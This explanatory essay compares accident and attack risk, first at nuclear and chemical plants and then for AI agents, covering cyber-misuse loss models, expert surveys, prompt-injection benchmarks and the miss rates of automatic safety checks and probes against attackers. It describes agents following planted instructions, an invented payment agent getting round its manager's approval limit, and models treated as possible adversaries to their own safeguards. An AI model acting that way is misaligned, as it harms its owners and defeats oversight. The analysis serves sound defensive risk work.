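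### The break-even attack rate

The owner still can't tell from this how often somebody will attempt an attack. She can instead ask how frequent attempts would have to be before attacks mattered more than accidents.

Let *A* be the expected loss from accidents in a year, *L* the expected loss per attempted attack, and *n* the number of attempts a year. Attacks then cost *nL* a year on average, and the two losses are equal when *nL* = *A*. The break-even attack rate is therefore

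*n*\* = *A* / *L*

At the first depot, accidents cost £100,000 a year and an attempt costs £2.5 million on average, so the break-even rate is 0.04 attempts a year, or one in 25 years. If the owner is confident that attempts are rarer than that, she can conclude that accidents cause the larger expected loss without knowing whether the true interval between attempts is 50 years or 500.

If the actual rate of attacks is *n* and the break-even rate is *n*\*, attacks make up *n* / (*n* + *n*\*) of the total expected loss. This share is 50% at the break-even rate, 90% at nine times that rate, and 10% at a ninth of it.

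The calculation is even simpler when accidents and attacks lead to the same event, because the size of the loss cancels out. The invented cooling plant overheats by accident 11 times in a million years. If its guards stop 72% of attacks, as in the earlier example, 28% of attempts end in overheating. The break-even rate is therefore 11 / 0.28, or about 39 attempts in a million years, which is roughly one every 25,000 years. That rate is hard to judge, but across 400 such plants it would mean one attempt every 64 years. People who know the history of attacks on such plants could usefully debate whether to expect more or fewer than that.

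The break-even rate depends on the plant's accident total, which could be from about 3 to 33 in a million years because of the uncertainty about its operator. That puts the break-even point between one attempt in 85,000 years and one in 8,500. The comparison is settled if every plausible attack rate lies on the same side of that range. If some lie inside it, nobody knows whether the risk from accidents or from attacks is larger.

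The rate and the loss also have to describe the same attempts. Teenagers who climb the fence for a dare are far more common than armed teams and far less likely to reach the pumps, so an owner who takes her attack rate from all trespassers and her loss from the armed teams will greatly exaggerate the risk. Brown and Cox describe a subtler version of this problem. An attacker who waits for a good chance of success makes fewer attempts than an impatient one, but a larger share of them succeed, so *n* and *L* both depend on his patience.

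As with the cameras at the fireproofed plant, the attack rate at which a security measure pays for itself is different from the rate at which attacks cause as much loss as accidents. A patrol that costs the depot £20,000 a year and halves an intruder's chance of success is worth buying if attempts occur more often than once in about 62 years. If they occur once in 40 years, the owner should buy the patrol even though accidents still cause the larger loss.

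The methods differ in which kinds of relative weight they can supply:

| Method | Share of expected loss | Rank order | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-vulnerability-consequence formula | Yes, if somebody supplies the attack probability | On the same condition | Only with the costs of protection added |
| Conditional risk | No | Among attacks only | No |
| Stated threat | No | No | The cost of defeating that adversary |
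| Attacker-defender game | No | Among attacks only | How to divide a security budget |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Yes, if the adversary can choose not to attack | On the same condition | Only with the costs of protection added |
| Robust choice | A range | Only if it holds across the range | Yes, but the worst case decides it |
| Break-even rate | Which side is larger, if the attack rate is clearly above or below it | No | Whether a given measure is worth buying |

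### Regulators and courts

American nuclear regulators chose not to give attacks a probability long before DHS existed. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 left sabotage out of its estimates because its staff knew no way to calculate how likely it was. They argued that successful sabotage should do no more damage than the worst accidents they had studied. That may limit *L* but not *n*. The National Research Council quotes Norman Rasmussen, who directed the study, as writing a year later that its basic assumption of random failure was "surely not valid" for deliberate acts such as the theft of nuclear material.

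The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Under one of them, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in an accident. The policy statement excludes sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring the risk. It also commits the NRC to keeping that risk at its present level, which it describes as very low. The commissioners may have been right about the level, but by their own account they couldn't measure it. In practice, a plant can meet the goals with a calculation that includes no attacks.

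Opponents of two nuclear projects later asked the courts whether the lack of a probability estimate excused the NRC from considering attacks. Both cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions.

The first case concerned a store for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review, partly because it could not determine the risk and thought any analysis would be meaningless. In 2006, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected this reasoning. The judges held that an agency can study an unlikely event with grave consequences without knowing its precise probability. They also noted that the NRC was already putting great effort into defending plants against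 terrorists, which was hard to square with calling attacks too speculative to examine. After a further review, the NRC concluded in 2007 that the store would have no significant environmental effect.

In 2009 another federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC*. The state wanted the NRC to consider an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek reactor's licence. The court held that the law covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist's independent act breaks that connection. It added that the NRC had already studied sabotage in general terms and concluded that the radioactive release would be no worse than in a severe accident, and that New Jersey had not shown this analysis to be inadequate.

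The second court based its decision mainly on who causes the harm, and did not rule that an attack must have a probability before anyone can study it. After the ruling, the NRC continued to examine terrorist attacks in environmental reviews for sites in the western states and kept its old position elsewhere. Whether a plant's review covered an attack therefore depended on the plant's location, not on how likely anyone thought the attack was.

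## How AI risk analysis treats accidents and attacks now

Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants usually have frequency estimates for accidents but only ratings or scenarios for attacks. AI risk researchers, by contrast, have estimated yearly losses from several kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack but have made far fewer such estimates for accidents. Most of the attack estimates cover misuse of AI and leave out attacks on the AI system itself.

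### Catalogues, official reports and laws

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts published descriptions of AI risks by intent, among other things. Its compilers coded 35% of the 777 risks in the first version, released in 2024, as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The rest did not clearly fit either label. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

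The near tie is not evidence that accidents and attacks are equally common or harmful, because the repository counts entries in documents, not events. As with any list of scenarios, the totals depend on how finely each framework divides its risks.

The repository also defines "intentional" more broadly than the intention test does. An entry qualifies if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI system is pursuing it. The payment by the agent that finds a way round its manager's approval limit could therefore count as intentional, although the agent's owner would call it an accident.

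The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Three usually involve a person who means harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control. Under the Code, developers should model these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that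 researchers don't agree on what they are.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds don't distinguish accidents from attacks, but the law also requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that recommended wrong drug doses because of an ordinary error could kill 60 people without clearly meeting the definition.

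Auditors have a practical reason to separate accidents from attacks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts deliberate attacks and unintended failures in different categories because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. This helps a company decide who should work on each, but not how much work each deserves. The taxonomy also groups misuse with attacks on AI systems, although the two can need different defences. For example, blocking forged invoices does not stop a company's customers from using its chatbot for fraud.

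### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI, the research organisation where most of the Touzet team works, has made the most detailed attempt to put numbers on such categories. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps that lead from a scenario to an expected yearly loss.

First, the analysts combine types of attacker, target and method into scenarios. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so they keep a small set, mostly kinds that have been common in the past, plus a few that AI might make possible. Second, they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. Third, they estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident reports and historical rates.

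The next two steps account for AI. The analysts pick an indicator of what an AI system can do, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that attackers have a system that can reliably do this task and all the easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to write a particular kind of malicious program. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

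In the last step, a computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges and calculates the yearly loss. It repeats this many times, covering all the experts, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. An analyst can then say, for example, that there is a 20% chance that the yearly damage exceeds £50 million.

An invented example shows how the factors combine:

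| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 12% |
| Damage per success | £1 million | £1.1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | £20 million | £39.6 million |

The expected loss almost doubles, even though no factor rises by more than a quarter. A developer who looked at each factor alone might think the AI system had little effect.

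In effect, this is the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula with the attack rate split in two. The split is useful because AI can affect the two parts differently, by attracting people who could not have attacked before and by letting existing attackers work faster. But like the original formula, the method doesn't account for the fact that more people will try an attack that usually works, an omission Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of outcomes. The method therefore probably underestimates risks where a few rare events cause most of the damage.

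In a test of the review process, an expert received a cyberattack model in which three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, had been changed. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and one model, and he may have objected because the figures were far from conventional opinion, which could itself be wrong.

Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for loss of control too, since that also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. The third step is awkward to apply, because without AI there are no AI systems to lose control of, and so there is no baseline. There is also little earlier work on loss of control to build on. The quantified studies they cite are mostly about attacks, including AI-enabled computer worms, an epidemic started by a lone terrorist, and the steps of a cyberattack that AI makes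 cheaper.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The same team applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model divides an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and measures harm in dollars per year.

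Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. This model alone required about 50 estimates from each specialist, each with a range and a reason. For the other eight models, a language model generated the estimates by simulating five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible figures.

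With the AI systems available in October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. Losses from amateur phishing rose most, because AI can write convincing personal messages and gather information about the recipients. Losses generally rose further when the team assumed an AI system that could do even the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

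Expected losses fell in the other two models, which cover espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' estimates, the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But part of the fall is an artefact of the method, because these estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowered the averages.

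For the ransomware model, human and simulated experts estimated similar probabilities, with an average difference of no more than 6%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. It is also hard to estimate how many people will attempt an attack.

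Better records would help only partly, because attackers rarely reveal their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect and often don't report those. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their finding that AI raises the risk in most of the scenarios is more credible than any specific estimate of how much. Even exact figures would not show how much accidents matter relative to attacks, because none of the nine models includes an accident.

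### Thresholds, pathways and incompetence

An earlier paper by Jackson and others, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, uses a Bayesian network for the narrower purpose of calculating the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold set in advance. The analyst draws a network of everything that affects whether an AI-enabled cyber threat becomes intolerable, including the defences, rather than following one attack from start to finish. Crossing the threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

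In their later review, Jackson and colleagues describe the approach's limits. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow quickly. A fact with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, while one with ten causes needs 1,024, and experts have to estimate many of them from little data. A regulator could use a network of this kind to judge whether the risk of cyberattack is too high, but not whether accidents deserve more attention, because the network doesn't include accidents.

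Wisakanto and colleagues come closer to a joint treatment in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). In their method, analysts go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of impact, and ask how each could lead to harm, rather than starting from a list of well-known attacks. They consider harm from both competence, such as an agent writing persuasive letters, and incompetence, such as an agent misreading invoices. They then trace paths forward from the system to society and backward from possible harms to the system, and summarise the results in a report card.

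This is a better starting point than separate lists, because examining one feature can reveal both a misuse risk and a malfunction. The method gives likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude rather than exact probabilities. This avoids overstating the evidence, but it limits the comparison. If each band covers a factor of ten, two hazards in the same band may differ almost tenfold in likelihood, so the bands may not show which is more likely.

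Murray and colleagues quote a formula from this work in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three terms:

P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

The formula suits harms that come from a system's capabilities better than harms that come from capabilities it lacks. The agent that misreads invoices can cause harm without anyone misusing it. An analyst could adapt the formula by estimating how likely the agent is to be working on a task it can't do reliably, and how likely harm is if it gets the task wrong. Without a change like this, she would identify accidents in the first half of the method but have no natural place for them in the calculation.

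Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum were already using a fault tree for AI in 2016, when they published a model of how an AI system far more intelligent than people might cause a catastrophe. The model combined the fault tree with a diagram of possible interventions, and included both features of the system and how people developed and managed it. They offered it as a foundation for later calculations.

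### What 22 experts found missing

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and governance. Their paper covers catastrophic misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as parts of the loss-of-control problem. It mostly leaves out everyday failures of AI systems, and this scope reflects the field's focus.

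Their review of the literature on catastrophic AI risk concludes that researchers have become better at describing scenarios but still have limited methods for estimating their probabilities or systematically comparing their importance. These limits affect comparisons between two attacks as well as between an attack and an accident. They also mean that the imbalance in AI is between a few rough estimates and almost none.

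Workshop participants pointed out that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, a problem also seen in the plant examples. A system that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has 45. Modelling every link would require more estimates than anyone can supply, so the paper recommends keeping models small.

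Participants also suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the scenarios that could happen. This matters less to a company that only needs to know which of two safeguards removes more risk, since two models whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold may still rank the safeguards in the same order. But a lower bound is of little help to a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough, because the true risk could be far higher.

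Analysts could also check their models of accidents and misuse in different ways. For misuse, they can test one part of the model by having novices attempt a task with and without an AI system. For loss of control, they have few past cases and no shared catalogue of steps comparable to MITRE ATT&CK. Ordinary errors should be the easiest of the three to check, since a company whose agent pays 10,000 invoices a month can count the wrong payments.

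Jackson and colleagues also doubt that PRA can be transferred to AI without major changes, a concern Heidy Khlaaf raised in 2023. PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and their errors may not look like errors.

### Fixed requirements beside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. In all five, they found that regulators or operators set fixed requirements for unacceptable outcomes and use probabilities to assess the wider range of risks. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI.

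Aviation has one of the best-known numerical limits. Under American guidance, which Murray and colleagues cite, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. An engineer can work towards such a figure because she knows how the parts behave and has tested them separately. A fixed requirement instead specifies what the design must withstand, however improbable the event.

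Nuclear plants already choose their method partly by motive, using probabilities for accidents and a fixed requirement, the design basis threat, for attacks. This does not weigh accidents against attacks. AI regulators would have the same problem if they used probabilities for accidents and fixed requirements for misuse.

AI developers also have a more basic difficulty with fixed requirements, because training produces a model's internal workings without anyone specifying them, whereas a reactor's designers know what each part is for. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety properties developers can prove. In the meantime, they suggest that regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the risk models, and compare the results with limits on what society will tolerate. Developers would have to put accidents and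 attacks in the same units if the limit applied to total expected harm, but not if each type of risk had its own limit.

### How experts weigh the two

Developers' published safety frameworks don't compare the risk from accidents with the risk from attacks. Murray and colleagues describe how companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test whether a model has reached them, and apply stronger safeguards if it has. These tests can show that a model could help with a cyberattack, but they don't estimate how much damage to expect each year from cyberattacks or from the model's own mistakes.

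A definition broad enough for both does exist. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to keep estimates of AI risk up to date, defines risk as the expected harm over all possible outcomes of a system's behaviour in a given period:

R = Σ p(ω) L(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the harm it causes. An analyst could sort the outcomes into accidents and attacks and compare the two subtotals. The definition doesn't require this, and she would still have the usual problem of finding p(ω) when an outcome depends on somebody's choice. None of the quantitative models described above has produced the two subtotals for a real AI system.

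The nearest thing to a common scale is an opinion survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and could change their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

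| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The second row covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The third covers AI systems that act against human goals or values, which count as accidents under the intention test. Misuse averages slightly higher than misalignment, with or without safeguards. But a gap of four points is too small to show which is greater, because the interval around the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 27%.

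The first row, "dangerous capabilities", makes the comparison harder still because it covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures. An analyst who treats the percentages as points and adds them up would get a misuse share under existing practices of 71% (42.5 out of 59.5) if she counts all of the first row as misuse, and 35% (21 out of 59.5) if she counts none of it. Adding the percentages is itself questionable, because the categories overlap and the same bioweapon attack could appear in two of them.

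The scale also has no upper limit. A loss of $100 billion and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic, so two risks can have similar probabilities of catastrophe but very different expected losses. If the average catastrophe from misalignment were ten times as bad as the average one from weapons and cyberattacks, misalignment would account for 89% of the expected loss from the two, despite its lower probability. The survey can't show whether catastrophes from misalignment would be that much worse.

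Each participant also rated only the subjects they knew, with 125 claiming expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. People who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do, and the size of that difference may vary between the two groups. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do.

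The survey is better evidence about ordinary failures than these three rows suggest. False or misleading information that AI systems spread unintentionally ranked fifth in average severity, at 3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. Its chance of catastrophe was much lower than theirs, at 12.8%, so the experts apparently expected much of its harm to come from non-catastrophic events, which an analysis limited to catastrophes would miss.

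### When only one side has numbers

Cyberattacks are easier to model than many AI accidents because there is a shared catalogue of attack techniques, companies collect threat intelligence, and people already measure the losses in money. These reasons are unrelated to how important attacks are. If analysts model what is easiest, their estimates will tend to make attacks look more important.

The simplest mistake is to treat a missing estimate as zero. Few analysts would do this openly, but a chart of "quantified risks" that contains nine cyberattacks and no accidents has the same effect, because someone using it to divide a budget would give no money to preventing accidents.

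Incomplete scenario lists cause a less visible distortion. Suppose accidents and attacks involving an AI system each cost £50 million a year, and analysts model scenarios covering 60% of the attack losses but only 10% of the accident losses. Their totals are £30 million for attacks and £5 million for accidents, so attacks appear to cause 86% of the harm when they cause half. In general, the estimated ratio of attack to accident losses is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares covered. An analyst who can't estimate what share of the losses each list covers can't correct the result, even if she has estimated the listed scenarios carefully.

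The imbalance can also sustain itself. Risk models are used partly to identify which new tests would reduce uncertainty most, and analysts who use a detailed cyberattack model will identify further cyberattack tests. The results improve that model and make it more useful for the next decision. This process does not identify tests for accidents that nobody has modelled.

Comparisons can also understate attacks, because many attack estimates measure only what AI adds. The cyberattack models separate the losses with AI from the losses attackers would have caused anyway. Accident estimates often have no such baseline, so analysts can easily end up comparing the increase in attack losses with total accident losses.

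The two measures, total loss and change in loss, can rank accidents and attacks differently. Suppose a company replaces a clerk with an AI agent. Accidental wrong payments fall from £50,000 a year to £30,000 because the agent makes fewer slips, but fraud losses rise from £10,000 to £25,000 because the agent is easier to trick. Accidents still cause about 55% of the total loss, so a manager who wants to know where the company loses most money should look at them first. A manager who wants to know what new danger the agent has introduced should look at fraud, where losses have risen by £15,000. Comparing the £30,000 lost to accidents with the £15,000 rise in fraud would help neither manager, because it compares a total with a change.

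## Applying the joint methods to an AI system

A company that wants to weigh accidents against attacks on its AI agent needs both in the same units. Plant engineers already have the parts of a method for this: one model of the route to harm, failure probabilities for accidents, chances of success for a stated attacker, and a break-even attack rate for comparing the two. The argument for using these parts on AI has five premises:

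1. Accidents and attacks lead to the same harmful end states and meet the same safeguards on the way.
2. Analysts can list those end states.
3. They can measure how often each safeguard fails, both against ordinary mistakes and against deliberate attempts.
4. They can set a limit on what the attacker is able to do.
5. Accidents and attacks stay separable when the AI system selects its own actions.

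### Shared end states and safeguards

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that specialists in AI, computer security and process safety should study a single shared path from digital disturbance to physical damage. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, reasons that a reactor responds to its temperature and pressure regardless of who or what disturbed them. An operator's slip, a software defect, a hijacked control program or an AI system's own decision can therefore all start the same runaway reaction.

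A study of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, gives this some support. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks for such agents, built around eight kinds of damage, including deleted data and leaked information. In some tasks, an attacker has planted malicious instructions in the project's files. Others have no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous way of doing a reasonable job. In the rest, the files show that the requested action would be unsafe. Each group includes all eight kinds of damage.

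Accidents and attacks can also share safeguards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, misjudges what an action will affect, follows planted instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. One automatic check blocks the action in all four cases.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains why the joint analysis should start from safety. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work tries to protect the system from hostile people. An analyst who models only threats to an agent will miss the harm it does when nobody attacks it. A safety assessment can cover both accidents and attacks, because it can treat a threat as a kind of hazard.

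But Khlaaf also objects to borrowing fault trees and similar techniques, because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same conditions produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. A "mean time between failures" therefore doesn't describe software the way it describes a pump. AI adds a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

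This is right about the software, but a systematic fault can still cause accidents at a steady rate, because the inputs that trigger it can arrive at a steady rate. Suppose an agent always misreads one unusual invoice layout, which appears on one invoice in 10,000. A company that receives 10,000 invoices a month will see about one such error a month and can enter that figure in a fault tree. The figure depends on the company's suppliers as well as the agent, so another company can't reuse it. It also doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who knows about the layout can use it to cause the error every time. A second copy of the same model wouldn't catch the error, because it would misread the same layout.

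Accidents and attacks can therefore share a diagram without sharing its numbers, as they do when analysts convert a plant's accident tree for sabotage.

### Listing the end states

A PRA starts from a list of harmful events. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that this makes PRA impractical for systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. These systems are too new and complex for anyone to list everything that could go wrong and estimate how often it will, and adaptive adversaries make both tasks harder.

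They recommend more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities, drawn from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. A designer can add a margin of safety, make the system stop and call a person when something odd happens, or put barriers between users and sensitive data. The catalogue also includes fault trees and HAZOP studies, used to find problems without numbers. Gutfraind and a colleague had earlier tried the catalogue on a language-model system that sometimes gave false answers. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that another 31% had already been considered or adopted. The trial covered only one project and did not consider attacks.

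Their argument is strong against a PRA of a general-purpose model but weaker against a PRA of an agent with one job. Khlaaf suggests describing the conditions in which a system should work properly, then assessing each use separately. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions an operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

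For an agent that can only send payments, the list of end states is short: money goes to the wrong account, in the wrong amount, at the wrong time or not at all. The ways of reaching these states may be unlimited, but analysts can work backwards from them, as analysts of vital areas do from a few kinds of release.

An owner also can't use the catalogue alone to decide how to spend a limited budget. Gutfraind and Bier narrow it to a few dozen strategies by asking how much is at stake, what resources the project has and whether adversaries matter, but an owner who can afford only three still has to pick. Gutfraind and Bier accept that estimated frequencies may lead to more cost-effective protection once there are enough data. They also warn that overlapping safeguards can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Their strategies are a good source of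 candidates, but the owner still needs a quantitative comparison to choose among them.

### Measuring safeguards under ordinary and hostile use

The joint methods need two miss rates for each safeguard, one for mistakes and one for attacks. Some developers and researchers have started to publish both.

Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. This reverses the pattern in the plant examples, where safeguards did worse against attackers than against accidents. The comparison is uncertain, because with 52 cases the true miss rate for real overreach could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic attempts also came from a fixed set, whereas a real attacker could study the check and adjust.

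The choice of safeguard can matter as much as the choice of attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained a detector on ordinary use to predict from a model's internal activity whether its next action would be wrong. With one model, the detector gave a wrong action a higher risk score than a right one 69.5% of the time in ordinary use, where guessing would give 50%. That figure was slightly higher in two hostile conditions but fell to 43.1% in a third, worse than guessing. A simpler signal, based on how uncertain the model was about its own output, stayed between 73% and 77% in all four conditions. The detector's performance also fell with the two other models in the third hostile condition, but by much less.

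An AI system can also do well in tests with malicious users but badly in ordinary use. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of the lowest rates of unsafe behaviour when users had malicious aims, but the highest of all the models, 85.7%, when users meant no harm. The model is now old, but a developer who had tested it only for misuse would have considered it one of the safest.

Hu and colleagues compared the two causes across 13 models. The agents did harm in 70.1% of runs with planted instructions and 68.3% of runs with no attacker. These rates leave out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused it needlessly. When the files showed that a request was unsafe, the agents did harm in 82.5% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm less often with planted instructions (43.7%) than without an attacker (60.2%), while GPT-5.4 did harm slightly more often with them (64.0% against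 60.6%).

Hu and colleagues wrote the tasks to provoke harm, so the figures for both accidents and attacks are conditional on an agent meeting such a task. They don't measure how often an agent will meet one at work, so they don't show that accidents and attacks matter about equally.

Analysts can measure safeguards against both accidents and attacks, but they can't infer one miss rate from the other. The most useful test would compare a single safeguard's record on real mistakes with its record against attackers who had time to study it, using the same end state for both.

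### Setting a limit on the attacker

The miss rate for attacks means little unless the tester specifies the attacker. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), the same detector of high-stakes conversations missed 19.1% of cases when one AI model played the attacker, 43.8% with another and 76.2% with a third.

The nuclear industry deals with this by writing down a design basis threat and testing against it. An AI developer can do the same if it describes the assumed attacker beside every figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, that used planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models with the automatic check switched on. However, the firm had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result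 applies to an attacker who hasn't practised on the newer ones. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Limits on attackers' skill don't last long, because attackers can use each new AI model too. Defences also change. After another firm, Apollo Research, attacked Anthropic's check, Anthropic strengthened it and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

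An owner has more control over the number of tries than over the attacker's skill. An attacker who succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so limiting skill does little unless the owner also limits repetition. Anthropic's coding agent falls back on human approval after the check has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. A company could similarly suspend payments after a few rejected orders.

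This premise therefore holds for a stated attacker over a short period. An analyst can use it to compare safeguards this year, but she shouldn't expect the figures to stay valid for as long as those for a nuclear or chemical plant.

### When the system selects its own actions

A capable AI system may respond to its safeguards, unlike a pump, which does not react to the alarm that monitors it. If a safeguard blocks a task, the system may look for a way around it, as the invoice agent did when it bypassed its manager's approval. That counted as an accident, although the safeguard did not fail at random.

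Gutfraind and Bier say that as language models become more capable, designers will increasingly have to treat the models themselves as potential adversaries. In its first account of the check, Anthropic said it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests each one for this.

Even the familiar causes can be hard to separate. Hu and colleagues had an automated judge assign a cause to each harmful run. In tasks with planted instructions, the judge attributed 58.6% of harmful runs to the agent following those instructions and 35.9% to the agent misunderstanding the task. In tasks without planted instructions, it still attributed 4.4% of harmful runs to them. Hu and colleagues knew which tasks contained an attack, but a company reviewing its own logs usually would not.

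An analyst could model an AI system's self-chosen actions separately from accidents and attacks. She would estimate the expected loss per attempt to get past a safeguard, as she does for a human attacker, and would not use the rate at which safeguards miss ordinary mistakes. But she would also need to know how often the system makes such attempts, which might change whenever the company adds a safeguard.

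This is the weakest of the five premises. It is reasonable for a simple agent that cannot reach its safeguards, because the extra line is then probably small. For a more capable system, comparing accidents with attacks may leave out much of the risk.

### An invented payment agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order its largest payments. An automatic check compares each order with the contract, and then a human reviewer looks at the order. If both approve, the company sends the payment. All the figures in this example are invented.

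| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| How often it starts | 2 wrong orders a year | Unknown |
| Chance of passing the check | 1 in 100 | 30% |
| Chance of passing the reviewer | 1 in 20 | 50% |
| Loss if the money leaves | $10 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss | $10,000 a year | $6 million per attempt |

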